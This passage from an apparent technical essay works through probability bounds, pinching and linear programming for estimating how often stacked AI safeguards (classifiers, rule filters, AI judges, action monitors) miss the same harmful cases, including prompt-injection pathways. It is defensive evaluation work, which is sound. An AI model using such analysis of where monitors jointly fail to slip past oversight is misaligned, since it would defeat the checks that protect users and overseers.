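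Almost all of that difference comes from how the two studies define correlation. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues used φ, while Ferson and colleagues used the coefficient from the Frank family of dependence formulas. For failures this rare, a Frank coefficient of 0.15 leaves the joint failure rate close to the independent product, whereas a φ of 0.15 makes it more than a thousand times larger. Copying "0.15" from one study into the other would therefore give a very different answer, which is another reason to report joint rates.

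The version with intervals also lets us compare learning a relation with learning a probability. In this version, S fails between 50 and 150 times per million and K2 between 25 and 35 times. With nothing known about dependence, the result is [25, 190.5]. Fixing the AND gate to independence removes 91% of that width, and any other joint failure rate would remove at least 76%. Learning exactly how often S fails would remove 30% if the answer were 100 per million, and between 0 and 60% for other answers. Learning K2's exact probability would remove 6%, and learning any other component's would remove at most 18%. So the relation at the AND gate is still the best thing to study, even when every component probability is uncertain.

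### A gate can join more than two components

The AND gate joins the pressure switch to a compound event, the failure of S1, K1 or R. To measure this relation, a tester must record in each trial whether the switch failed and whether *any* of the other three failed. Testing the switch with just one of them gives less information.

Suppose a joint test covers only the switch and the timer, and finds that they fail independently. The switch could still fail together with S1 up to 30 times per million, and with K1 another 30 times. The upper end of the result therefore falls only to about 95, a reduction of 38% instead of 95%. Depending on the joint rate the test finds, the reduction could range from about 10% to 67%. Testing the switch with S1 alone, or with K1 alone, would not narrow the interval whatever the result, because the timer could still fail every time the switch does.

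How the analyst writes the tree also affects the bounds. Adding up the five cut sets gives an upper end of 195, while working through the gates gives 135. The switch appears in three of the cut sets, so the sum allows it to take part in 160 joint failures per million when it fails only 100 times. Working through the gates avoids this because each component appears once. Ferson and colleagues note that some trees can't be rearranged this way, and that finding the tightest bounds for large trees can then take an impractical amount of computation. Looser bounds are still valid and much easier to calculate, but a pinching table based on them may partly reflect the width added by the method.

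### Two harm pathways

Fault trees are harder to build for AI systems than for pumps. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify failure modes in advance, which is a poor fit for language models in open-ended environments. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) still recommends fault trees for deciding which of many harm pathways to quantify first, because minimal cut sets show the most direct routes to failure. But a cut set doesn't show how often its members fail together. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies, but experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Pinching can at least show which of those numbers are worth the effort of estimating.

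A hypothetical assistant faces two kinds of harmful attempt. In 80% of attempts, a user directly asks for something harmful. An input classifier misses 5% of these requests and an output classifier misses 12%. In the other 20%, someone hides instructions in a document that the assistant reads. A document scanner misses 10% of these attempts and an action monitor misses 15%. Nobody has tested either pair together.

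| Pathway | Share of attempts | Smaller miss rate | Joint miss rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.8 | 0.05 | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.04] |
| Hidden instructions | 0.2 | 0.10 | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.02] |

Each attempt uses exactly one pathway, so no relation between the pathways is unknown and their contributions to the risk add. The risk interval is [0, 0.06]. Measuring the joint miss rate for direct requests narrows the interval by 0.04, or 67%, and measuring the one for hidden instructions narrows it by 0.02, or 33%. These reductions are the same whatever the tests find. For example, if the test for direct requests found a joint miss rate of 0.01, the risk interval would become [0.008, 0.028].

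The pair guarding against direct requests therefore comes first, even though the other pair has a wider range of possible joint miss rates. The order depends on the share of attempts each pair faces as well as on the safeguards, and it would reverse if direct requests made up less than two thirds of attempts.

The ranking would also reverse if every attacker tried both pathways in each attempt. The shares would no longer matter, and the chance that at least one pathway fails would lie in [0, 0.15]. Measuring the pair for hidden instructions would then remove 67% of that interval's width, and the pair for direct requests would remove 33%.

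## Ranking single pairs when every safeguard must miss

A joint test of two safeguards gives the failure probability of a stack with only those two. In a longer stack, the other safeguards may stop some, all or none of the cases the tested pair lets through, so how much one test narrows the interval depends on which pair the developer tests.

### The interval after one joint test

Suppose a stack has n safeguards and a test has found q_ij, the joint miss rate of safeguards i and j. An analyst can treat "i and j both miss" as a single event with probability q_ij. The stack fails if that event happens and the other n − 2 safeguards also miss. That leaves n − 1 events to combine, and the Fréchet bounds give:

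- Upper end: the smaller of q_ij and the lowest miss rate among the other safeguards
- Lower end: max(0, q_ij + the sum of the other miss rates − (n − 2))

Ferson and colleagues combine several events in the same way, two at a time. Here a measurement replaces the first combination. If the stack has only two safeguards, both ends of the interval equal q_ij.

In longer stacks, these limits are the tightest possible, because q_ij doesn't restrict where the other safeguards' misses fall. Take safeguards A and B again, which miss 50 and 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, and suppose a test finds 5 cases that both miss. If a third safeguard, C, misses 200 cases, those could include any number of the 5 shared misses, so anywhere from 0 to 5 cases could get past the stack. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) proves limits of this kind by drawing each event as a layer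 over a line of length 1, then rearranging pieces of the layers until the overlap reaches the bound.

The formula is this short because only one joint rate is known. Finding the tightest interval for the chance that at least one event happens, given an arbitrary collection of known joint probabilities, is NP-hard according to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026), so a fast general method is unlikely.

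The upper end simplifies to the smaller of q_ij and p_1, where p_1 is the lowest miss rate in the stack. If the tested pair includes the best safeguard, q_ij can't exceed p_1, and no other safeguard has a miss rate below p_1, so the upper end is q_ij. If the pair leaves the best safeguard out, p_1 is the lowest miss rate outside the pair.

If the safeguards mostly work, the lower end of the interval is zero. The test then reduces the width from p_1 to q_ij, a fractional reduction of 1 − q_ij / p_1. If q_ij is at least p_1, the test doesn't narrow the interval.

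### Six pairs in a stack of four

Suppose A and B keep their miss rates of 0.05 and 0.10, C misses 0.20 of harmful cases, and a fourth safeguard, D, misses 0.30. With no joint tests, the risk interval is [0, 0.05]. The table shows the effect of pinching each pair to independence.

| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Risk interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.005 | [0, 0.005] | 90% |
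| A and C | 0.010 | [0, 0.010] | 80% |
| A and D | 0.015 | [0, 0.015] | 70% |
| B and C | 0.020 | [0, 0.020] | 60% |
| B and D | 0.030 | [0, 0.030] | 40% |
| C and D | 0.060 | [0, 0.050] | 0% |

C and D come last because they would share 6% of harmful cases, and A alone already limits the stack's miss rate to 5%.

If we assume that safeguards miss independently, the two strongest safeguards are the top-ranked pair in any stack like this one. The reduction is largest for the pair with the smallest joint miss rate, which under independence is the product of the two lowest individual miss rates.

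For the three pairs that include A, the reduction is the share of A's misses that the other safeguard catches. Pinching to independence assumes that B, which catches 90% of harmful cases in general, also catches 90% of A's misses. The ranking in the table is therefore only a ranking of the separate miss rates, which the developer already had, and gives no information about which safeguards tend to miss the same cases.

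Separate miss rates can be a poor guide to what a safeguard adds. Yang added rules for cloud services to a rule layer, and its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught none of the cases that had got past any group of three AI judges. Almost every case they newly caught was one that all four judges had already caught.

### Other targets remove the ranking

A test might instead show that the weaker safeguard in a pair misses everything the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate then equals the lower of the two miss rates. That rate is at least 0.05 for all six pairs in the example, so the interval stays at [0, 0.05] and the reduction is 0%.

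At the other extreme, a test might find that two safeguards never miss the same case. Nothing could then get past the whole stack, so the interval would shrink to zero. This 100% reduction is possible for every pair here, including C and D.

Every value in between is also possible, so without prior knowledge about dependence, all six pairs have the same range of reductions, 0 to 100%, and pinching can't rank them. The order in the table came entirely from choosing independence as the target.

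Testing the pressure tank's AND gate always narrowed the interval, because the test covered everything that the gate joined. A test of A and B covers only half of this stack, so it may not narrow the interval. Even if A and B miss exactly the same cases, C and D may catch all of those cases or none.

If B misses everything that A misses, B adds nothing to the stack, and the developer could remove it without raising the risk. The test would have been worth running for that reason even though the reduction is 0%, but width also leaves out this benefit.

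Weak safeguards are an exception, because two safeguards whose miss rates add up to more than 1 must miss some of the same cases. One filter Yang tested, a list of 50 forbidden patterns, missed 85.7% of the actions it should have blocked. If D had that miss rate, C and D would both miss at least 0.20 + 0.857 − 1 = 0.057 of harmful cases. This is more than A's miss rate of 0.05, so a joint test of C and D could never narrow the interval. The developer could skip that test without assuming anything about dependence.

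If every safeguard is weak, the pairs can have a definite order. Suppose three safeguards miss 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, perhaps because an attack is very effective. The baseline range for the probability that all three miss is then [0.1, 0.6].

| Pair tested | Possible joint miss rates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 0.3 to 0.6 | 60% |
| 60% and 80% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 40% |
| 70% and 80% | 0.5 to 0.7 | 20–40% |

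The first pair is the best one to test, whatever the result. The lower end of the interval is now above zero and rises with the joint miss rate, so finding a large overlap also narrows the interval. But developers hope for much better safeguards than these, and with better safeguards they need to know something about dependence before they can rank the pairs.

### Ruling out negative dependence

Some of that knowledge may be fairly easy to get. A developer might be confident that two safeguards are not negatively dependent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other less likely. Independence is then the best case, rather than falling between better and worse cases.

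The table shows the range of reductions that remain. Its last column gives the value of φ at which a test stops narrowing the interval.

| Pair | Reduction with no knowledge | Reduction without negative dependence | φ at which the reduction reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0–100% | 0–90% | 0.69 |
| A and C | 0–100% | 0–80% | 0.46 |
| A and D | 0–100% | 0–70% | 0.35 |
| B and C | 0–100% | 0–60% | 0.25 |
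| B and D | 0–100% | 0–40% | 0.15 |
| C and D | 0–100% | 0% | −0.05 |

We can now rule out the pair C and D, because its reduction is 0% even in the best case. The ranges for the other five pairs still overlap, because the two safeguards in any of those pairs might overlap completely. Knowing the sign of the dependence therefore eliminates one pair but doesn't rank the rest.

In general, a developer can drop a pair if the product of its two safeguards' miss rates is at least as large as the lowest miss rate in the stack. This rule never drops a pair that includes the best safeguard. The stronger the best safeguard is, the more of the other pairs the developer can drop. If A missed only 2% of cases, the developer could drop all three pairs without A.

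This screening doesn't change the baseline, because every pair of safeguards, and every group of three, could be exactly independent while no case ever gets past all four. Ruling out negative dependence for every pair therefore doesn't raise the lower end to 0.0003, the product of all four miss rates. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a related example of a multi-step agent. Every pair of steps is positively correlated, yet the chance that at least one step fails is 0.96, compared with 0.875 if the steps were independent.

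Raising the lower end to 0.0003 requires a stronger condition on the whole stack, called positive association. Under this condition, any two scores that never fall when more safeguards miss are not negatively correlated. A test of C and D could then raise the lower end to 0.001 at most, for a reduction of about 1.4%, and the pair would still rank last.

### When is it safe to rule it out?

The main argument for positive dependence is that some cases are hard for every safeguard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets it out for a model that writes code and a second system that checks the code for flaws, following a model of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee. The same algebra works for two safeguards. Each harmful case has some probability of getting past safeguard i and some probability of getting past safeguard j. If the two misses are independent once the case is given,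 then over all cases:

q_ij = p_i p_j + the covariance of the two probabilities

The covariance can't be negative if both probabilities rise, or at least never fall, as cases get harder on a single scale of difficulty.

For example, suppose half of all harmful cases are easy and half are hard. A misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, while B misses 2% and 18%. Their overall miss rates are still 0.05 and 0.10, but their joint miss rate is 0.0082 instead of 0.005, the product of those two rates. The safeguards don't influence each other, but they fail together more often because both miss more of the hard cases.

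Software experiments support this. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs written by coding agents produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Shared components can make the effect much stronger. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks that either failed. It therefore seems reasonable to rule out negative dependence between two safeguards built on the same model.

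The argument is weaker when the safeguards work differently, because cases that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose B misses 18% of the cases that are easy for A and 2% of those that are hard for A. The overall miss rates are again 0.05 and 0.10, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.0018, about a third of what it would be if the misses were independent. A rule filter and an AI judge might behave like this. The filter would miss a harmful action described in unusual words, which the judge might catch, and the judge might misread an encoded command that matches one of the filter's patterns.

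Designers of redundant software often want negative dependence, where each version is especially unlikely to fail on inputs where another is likely to. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of programs built in several different versions, describes this as even better than independence. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately using different methods can achieve it in principle. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers zero or positive covariance more likely, even for versions built in different ways. That is a judgment about what usually happens, but a developer needs to know about one particular pair. Even among the 48 agent-written programs, some failed on inputs outside the main clusters of shared failures.

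Yang's data show how hard it can be to determine the sign of a dependence by measurement. The φ values for the rule layer with each of the four AI judges ranged from slightly below zero to slightly above it. Yang also estimated odds ratios, for which 1 means independence and lower values mean negative dependence. All four 90% intervals included values on both sides of 1, and the narrowest ran from 0.36 to 1.35. These results are compatible with independence but don't rule out negative dependence.

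C and D can be dropped even if their dependence is slightly negative, as long as their joint miss rate is at least 0.05. This holds unless φ is below about −0.05. The lowest φ Yang measured for the rule layer and a judge was −0.038, although the true value could be lower.

If the developer is wrong about this, they only miss a chance to narrow the risk interval. Suppose harmful cases come in two equally common types. C misses 4% of the first type and 36% of the second, and D misses 54% and 6%. Their joint miss rate is 0.0216, and testing the pair would have narrowed the interval by 57%. A developer who dropped the pair would have spent the effort on another test, but the upper end of the interval would still have been valid.

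Assuming the opposite sign is much riskier. If a developer assumes that A and B can't be *positively* dependent, that assumption limits their joint miss rate to at most 0.005 and lowers the upper end of the stack's interval by 90% without any testing. If the assumption is wrong, the real risk could be ten times the stated limit.

### Plausible values of φ can reorder the pairs

Ruling out negative dependence left five pairs unranked. Estimates of how strongly the two safeguards in each pair depend on each other can rank these pairs, if the estimates are narrow enough.

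Using the same φ for every pair doesn't help much. At a φ of 0.2, the six reductions are about 64, 45, 30, 12, 0 and 0%, so the order is the same as under independence, except that B and D now tie for last with C and D. But there's no reason to expect every pair to have the same φ. If A and B are both AI classifiers, their φ might be 0.4. Their joint miss rate would then be:

0.005 + 0.4 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.031

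The reduction from testing A and B would be 38% instead of 90%. If the other pairs were independent, the pair would fall from first place to fifth, just behind B and D.

The developer probably won't know φ exactly, so giving each pair a range is better. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues point out that the joint probability rises with φ, so an analyst needs to calculate it only at the two ends of the range. If a guessed φ is impossible for a pair, their method uses the nearest Fréchet bound. For example, φ for A and D can't exceed 0.35, so a guess of 0.4 would count as complete overlap.

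Suppose A and B are AI judges, C is a rule filter and D is a human reviewer. In the next table, the ranges for pairs among A, B and C are close to what Yang measured for pairs of those kinds. The ranges for pairs that include D are guesses.

| Pair | Assumed φ | Joint miss rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.007–0.014 | 71–87% |
| B and C | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.015–0.026 | 48–70% |
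| A and D | 0 to 0.2 | 0.015–0.035 | 30–70% |
| A and B | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.025–0.044 | 12–51% |
| B and D | 0 to 0.2 | 0.030–0.057 | 0–40% |
| C and D | 0 to 0.2 | 0.060–0.097 | 0% |

A and C now come first for every combination of values in the table, because their lowest reduction, 71%, is above the highest for any other pair. The ranges for B and C, A and D, and A and B overlap, so any of these pairs could come second. The two strongest safeguards, which came first under independence, now have a reduction of at most 51%.

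These ranges should affect only the choice of test, and the baseline should stay at [0, 0.05]. If the developer treated the range for A and C as established, the upper end would fall to 0.014 before anyone had tested the actual safeguards. A rough estimate from somebody else's stack is good enough for choosing what to measure, since a mistake would only lead to one badly chosen test, but it isn't enough to support a claim about risk.

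The borrowed values are rough, partly because Yang's safeguards had different miss rates from these, and miss rates affect φ. The lead of A and C over A and D is fragile. If φ for A and C were 0.06 instead of at most 0.05, and A and D turned out to be independent, A and D would have been the better pair to test. The lead over A and B is safer. Even with φ for A and B at 0.3, the bottom of its range, A and B would be the better choice only if φ for A and C were above about 0.17.

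## Choosing several pairs to measure

The top two pairs in a single-pair ranking may not be the best choice for a developer with time for two joint tests. The second test may add nothing, because the first has already lowered the upper end further than the second can. The ranking can also miss two tests that achieve little separately but a lot together.

### Two tests that share a safeguard

For example, a stack might have three safeguards, A, B and C, with miss rates p_1 = 0.05, p_2 = 0.10 and p_3 = 0.20. One test measures q_12, the joint miss rate of A and B, and another measures q_13, the joint miss rate of A and C.

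Only cases that A misses can get past the whole stack. Some of those cases also get past B (q_12 of all harmful cases), and some also get past C (q_13). The stack misses the cases that belong to both groups. There can't be more of these than there are in the smaller group. And if the two groups together are larger than the set of A's misses, they must overlap by at least the excess. The limits are therefore:

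- Upper end: min(q_12, q_13)
- Lower end: max(0, q_12 + q_13 − p_1)

Before any joint test, the risk interval is [0, 0.05]. Suppose the tests find joint rates of 0.005 for A–B and 0.01 for A–C, as they would if the safeguards in each pair were independent. Alone, the A–B test would narrow the interval by 90% and the A–C test by 80%, as in the stack of four. Together they give [0, 0.005], so testing A–C after A–B does not narrow the interval further.

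Now suppose the joint rates are 0.03 for A–B and 0.04 for A–C. The A–B test alone cuts the width by 40%, and the A–C test alone cuts it by 20%. Together they give [0.02, 0.03], which cuts the width by 80%, more than the 60% sum of the separate reductions.

Of 1,000 harmful cases, A misses 50, of which B catches 20 and C catches 10. Even if B and C never catch the same case, they stop only 30 of the 50, so at least 20 get past all three safeguards. Testing only B or only C on A's misses can't establish this, because the untested safeguard might catch all the remaining cases. The interval is now narrow, but its lower end, 0.02, is 20 times the 0.001 that independence would give.

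The width after both tests is the smallest of four numbers: q_12, q_13, p_1 − q_12 and p_1 − q_13. It can't be more than half of p_1, so these two tests always remove at least half of the original width. Other pairs of tests don't guarantee this. For example, if testing A–B and B–C gives a joint rate of 0.05 for each, the interval is still [0, 0.05].

| Pairs tested | Range of reductions |
|---|---|
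| Any one pair | 0–100% |
| A–B and A–C | 50–100% |
| A–B and B–C | 0–100% |
| A–C and B–C | 0–100% |
| All three pairs | 50–100% |

So the developer can rank these plans without assuming anything about dependence, which they can't do for single pairs. The best two-test plan pairs the strongest safeguard with each of the others, and a third test doesn't improve the guarantee.

All of this assumes each test uses its own sample from the same population of harmful cases. If the developer can run all three safeguards on the same cases, they should do that and count the cases all three miss.

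### Longer stacks need more tests to raise the lower end

Suppose we add a fourth safeguard, D, with a miss rate of 0.30. Tests show that 4% of harmful cases get past both A and C, and 3.5% get past both B and D. The pairs have no safeguard in common, so these two sets of cases could be entirely separate, or the smaller could lie entirely within the larger. The share of harmful cases that all four miss is therefore in the interval [0, 0.035], which the B–D test would give alone. With tests like these, the lowest shared miss rate sets the upper end, and the other test doesn't narrow the interval.

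Testing A–B and A–C doesn't raise the lower end for this stack either, because D might catch everything that the other three miss. We can draw each safeguard as a dot and each tested pair as a line between two dots. If the safeguards mostly work, the lower end stays at zero until the lines connect all the dots, because until then the safeguards in one unconnected group could catch every case that gets past the others. Connecting n dots takes at least n − 1 lines, so a stack of four needs at least three tests and a stack of five needs at least four.

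A connected drawing with only n − 1 lines has no loops, and mathematicians call it a tree. For a tree of tests, the lower end is at least:

the sum of the measured joint rates − the sum of (d_i − 1) p_i over all safeguards

Here d_i is the number of tested pairs that include safeguard i. If the result is negative, the lower end is zero. The lower end comes from applying Hunter and Worsley's bound on the chance that at least one event happens to catches instead of misses. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (Padmanabhan and Natarajan, 2019) reviews that bound and shows how to calculate exact limits for any tree.

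If every test pairs A with another safeguard, the n − 1 tests together guarantee a reduction of at least 1/(n − 1), which is 50% for three safeguards, 33% for four and 25% for five. The guarantee weakens as the stack gets longer because A's misses can be divided up in more ways.

A developer who wants a single number instead of an interval can get one by assuming that B and C fail independently of each other among the cases A misses. With joint rates of 0.03 and 0.04, the stack's miss rate would then be 0.03 × 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.024. This is a reasonable central estimate, but nobody has measured whether the assumption holds. Padmanabhan and Natarajan compared such estimates with the exact limits in several examples and often found them far apart.

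### The general calculation

Simple formulas are hard to find when the tested pairs form loops or when several pathways can lead to harm. A linear program handles all these cases. It finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns must satisfy linear equations or inequalities.

For a stack of n safeguards, the program has these parts:

- **Unknowns.** There is one probability for each pattern of misses and catches, such as "A and C miss, B catches". With two possibilities per safeguard, there are 2^n patterns.
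- **Basic constraints.** No probability is negative, and they all sum to 1.
- **Separate miss rates.** For each safeguard i, the patterns in which it misses sum to p_i.
- **Joint miss rates.** For each tested pair, the patterns in which both miss sum to q_ij.
- **Objective.** The analyst solves the program twice, once for the smallest and once for the largest probability of the pattern in which every safeguard misses.

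George Boole posed this kind of problem, and Theodore Hailperin wrote it as a linear program in 1965. Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, point out that each value between the two answers is possible under some arrangement of the events, so only more information can narrow the interval. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (2003) extends the method to any system of components. For a fault tree, the analyst replaces the single all-miss pattern with the sum of all patterns that cause the top event.

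The next table gives one solution at each end of the interval for joint rates of 0.03 and 0.04, per 1,000 harmful cases.

| Safeguards that miss | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 | 30 |
| A and B only | 10 | 0 |
| A and C only | 20 | 10 |
| A only | 0 | 10 |
| B and C only | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 70 | 70 |
| C only | 160 | 160 |
| None | 720 | 720 |

Both columns reproduce every measured rate, so the two tests can't tell them apart.

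The program can also check whether a third test would help. If the stack's miss rate is 2%, B and C could both miss from 2% to 9% of cases. If it is 3%, they could both miss from 3% to 10%. A B–C test that found a joint miss rate between 3% and 9% would therefore leave the interval unchanged. But if B and C were independent, with a joint miss rate of 2%, the stack's miss rate would have to be exactly 2%.

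Even testing every pair usually leaves a range of possible miss rates for the whole stack. If all three pairs were exactly independent, the stack's miss rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.005, although full independence would make it 0.001. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives limits for larger numbers of pairwise independent events and constructs distributions that reach them.

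### Errors in the measured rates

A linear program can allow for sampling error by replacing an equation with a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the A–B test only narrows that pair's joint rate to between 0.025 and 0.035, and the A–C test narrows its pair's rate to between 0.035 and 0.045. The risk interval widens from [0.02, 0.03] to [0.01, 0.035], and the reduction falls from 80% to 50%. The lower end moves further than the upper end because it depends on the sum of the two joint rates, so their errors add together.

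Solving the program also gives a *dual value* for each constraint, which is how fast the answer changes when the number in that constraint changes slightly. For joint rates of 0.03 and 0.04, the dual values are:

| Rate | Effect on upper end | Effect on lower end | Effect on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B joint rate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A–C joint rate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A's miss rate | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B's or C's miss rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

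If the true A–B rate is 0.031 instead of 0.03, both ends of the interval rise by 0.001, so the width stays the same. If the true A–C rate is 0.041 instead of 0.04, only the lower end rises, so the interval narrows. A developer worried about the upper end should therefore retest A–B first.

Dual values describe only small changes. The A–B rate sets the upper end until it reaches 0.04, and above that the A–C rate sets it. Dual values also can't rank untested pairs, because an untested pair has no constraint in the program. The analyst has to assess such a pair by pinching, which means adding a constraint with a plausible joint rate and solving again.

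Dual values can also be used to check a reported limit without repeating the optimization. In Padmanabhan and Natarajan's version, each separate miss rate and each tested pair has a multiplier. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual program's conditions give a valid limit, though not always the tightest. For example, the lower end above can be checked with a total that adds 1 if A and B both miss, adds 1 if A and C both miss, and subtracts 1 if A misses. This total is 1 if all three miss and at most 0 otherwise, so q_12 + q_13 − p_1 can't exceed the stack's miss rate.

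The program may also have no solution. Padmanabhan and Natarajan give the example of three events that each happen half the time, and no two ever happen together. Any one pair can meet these conditions, but all three pairs can't at once. For safeguards, such a contradiction probably means that the tests used different populations of cases or that sampling error is larger than the developer thought.

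### How large can the system be?

A stack of seven safeguards has 128 patterns, which a computer can handle easily. Twenty components have about a million. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), recording whether a system works in each pattern, at one bit per pattern, takes 128 megabytes for 30 components and 128 gigabytes for 40. A linear program needs more memory because it stores a number for each pattern instead of one bit.

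Besides the storage problem, even checking that the numbers are consistent is NP-complete when every pair has a specified joint probability. But if the tested pairs form a tree, the number of variables in Padmanabhan and Natarajan's program grows only with the square of n. This suits a developer who can run few tests, since a tree also needs the fewest tests of any plan that can raise the lower end.

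For other large problems, analysts can solve a smaller program that keeps only totals over groups of patterns. Its limits are valid but may be wider than the full program's. *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, by Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, gives one that is exact for up to five events, though the full program has only 32 patterns at that size. Boros and Lee tested a different one on random problems with 7 to 18 events. Its upper limit on the chance that at least one event happens was too high by an average of 3.5% for 7 events and 13.7% for 18.

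Errors of that size could be serious for a safeguard stack. Here the "event" is a catch, and the chance that at least one safeguard catches a case is close to 1, so overestimating it by 3.5% could completely hide a stack miss rate of 2%. Random problems may not resemble real stacks, but a developer should use the full program whenever it is small enough to solve.

A system that is too large for one linear program can often be split into smaller parts. *Multi-scale reliability analysis and updating of complex systems* describes a general way to do this with linear programming. Splitting is especially easy if each attempt uses exactly one harm pathway, as in the earlier assistant example. Tests on different pathways then don't interact, so their reductions add up. The developer can find the best plan for each pathway separately and then divide the tests between them. For two pathways with five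 safeguards each, this takes two programs with 32 patterns each, instead of one with 1,024.

### Three ways to search

**Exhaustive search** tries every possible set of tests. Seven safeguards have 21 pairs, which gives 1,330 sets of three. With ten trial values for each joint rate, the analyst has to solve about 2.7 million small linear programs. A computer can handle that many, but the number grows quickly with more tests. The trial values should include some from the middle of each range. After testing A–B and A–C, for example, the interval is widest when each joint rate is half of A's miss rate, so trying only the extremes would overlook the widest interval.

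The analyst can rank the sets of pairs by the reduction each one guarantees or by the reduction it would give at the most plausible joint rates. Ranking by the guaranteed reduction requires no assumptions about dependence, but many sets tie at zero. Using plausible rates distinguishes between more sets, but may lead to a bad choice if the guesses are wrong.

**Greedy search** is much quicker. It picks the best single test, then repeatedly adds whichever test contributes most to those already chosen. It works well if each test is worth less once the others are done, but tests of safeguards can also be worth more together than separately. For example, the developer's best guesses for the stack of three might be 0.03 for A–B, 0.04 for A–C and 0.025 for B–C.

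| Pairs tested | Risk interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | [0, 0.03] | 40% |
| A–C | [0, 0.04] | 20% |
| B–C | [0, 0.025] | 50% |
| A–B and A–C | [0.02, 0.03] | 80% |
| A–B and B–C | [0, 0.025] | 50% |
| A–C and B–C | [0, 0.025] | 50% |
| All three | [0.02, 0.025] | 90% |

Greedy search starts with B–C. Neither of the other tests then improves the result, so a developer who stops there gets a 50% reduction. The best plan with two tests uses the other two pairs, which ranked last individually. One remedy is to consider adding two tests at a time as well as one. Another is to compare the greedy plan with a plan that pairs the strongest safeguard with each of the others.

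**Re-ranking after each result** uses what the developer has just learned. Suppose they test A–B first and find a joint rate of 0.03, so the interval is [0, 0.03]. Testing A–C would now certainly narrow it to a width of 0.02 or less, whereas testing B–C might not change it. A–C is therefore the better next test, although the developer could not have ranked these two tests at the start without making assumptions.

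If the A–B test finds 0.005 instead, the A–C test will help only if C misses less than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of the cases that A misses. The developer would probably do better to stop or work on another pathway. For a stack of three, an A–C test is certain to narrow the interval further if B missed more than half, but not all, of the cases that A missed.

A good sequential plan can't do worse than a fixed one, because the developer can always follow the fixed plan. But it takes longer, since each test has to finish before the next begins.

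### Greedy selection in structural reliability

The closest published method looks for the unknown dependencies that could make a structure unsafe. *A Copula-based Approach to Sensitivity to Correlations in Structural Reliability Problems* (Benoumechiara, Sueur and colleagues, 2016) applies it to a flood model with 28 pairs of inputs. For each pair, the method searches for the dependence that raises the failure probability most while all the other pairs stay independent. The paper notes that these single-pair scores have "no direct relation" to the score for all the pairs together.

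Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*, replaced this with a greedy search. The method assumes that analysts know the distribution of each input but not how the inputs depend on each other. It looks for the dependence that gives the worst output quantile, such as the level of a safety margin that the structure falls below only 1% of the time:

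1. Treat all the inputs as independent.
2. Let one more pair be dependent. Try different strengths for it and for the pairs already chosen, simulate the model each time, and record the lowest quantile.
3. Repeat step 2 for every remaining pair, and keep the pair that lowers the quantile most.
4. Continue until the quantile stops falling or the computing budget runs out.

The search relies on the sparsity assumption that only a few pairs have much influence on the worst case. Without it, there would be too many combinations to search.

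With three inputs, the greedy search and a grid search of 400 combinations found very similar minimum values. With ten inputs and 45 pairs, a grid search of 6,000 combinations did so badly that the worst case it found was better than the result under independence. The greedy search found a much worse case after making one pair dependent, and further pairs changed the result only slightly.

A four-input example is harder to interpret. The algorithm chose three pairs, all including the input with the largest weight, and the quantile went from −52.18 to −56.03 and then −56.23. But the printed formula is a sum with positive weights and inputs between 0 and 1, so it can't produce negative values. The formula or the description is probably wrong, so the example is weak evidence for the method.

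The industrial case is more useful because it concerns a component that must survive an accident, with six uncertain inputs and 13 pairs whose dependence nobody knew. The output was the ratio of the component's resistance to the stress on it, with a safety limit of 1. With the unknown pairs treated as independent, the 1% quantile was about 1.8. The grid search lowered it to about 1.2 and the greedy search to about 1.1, using only four dependent pairs beyond the one already known. Most of the apparent safety margin therefore depended on the assumption of independence. Experts had limited the range of each correlation, and the search used only one family of dependence formulas, so the true worst case could be even lower.

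Benoumechiara and colleagues start by assuming independence, then drop that assumption for one pair at a time to find the worst result. Pinching starts with unknown relations and fixes them to narrow the risk interval.

The greedy search starts from full independence, where the stack of A, B and C has a miss rate of 0.001. Letting only A and B depend on each other can raise that to 0.01, while letting only A and C or only B and C do so can raise it to just 0.005. The search would therefore pick A–B first. Letting A and C depend on each other as well could raise the miss rate to 0.05, the highest value possible. This gives an order, which pinching without assumptions did not. But if an A–B test found that B misses everything A misses, the risk interval would still be [0, 0.05]. The order shows which dependence could raise the miss rate most if the other pairs were independent, but it is little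 guide to what the developer would learn from a test.

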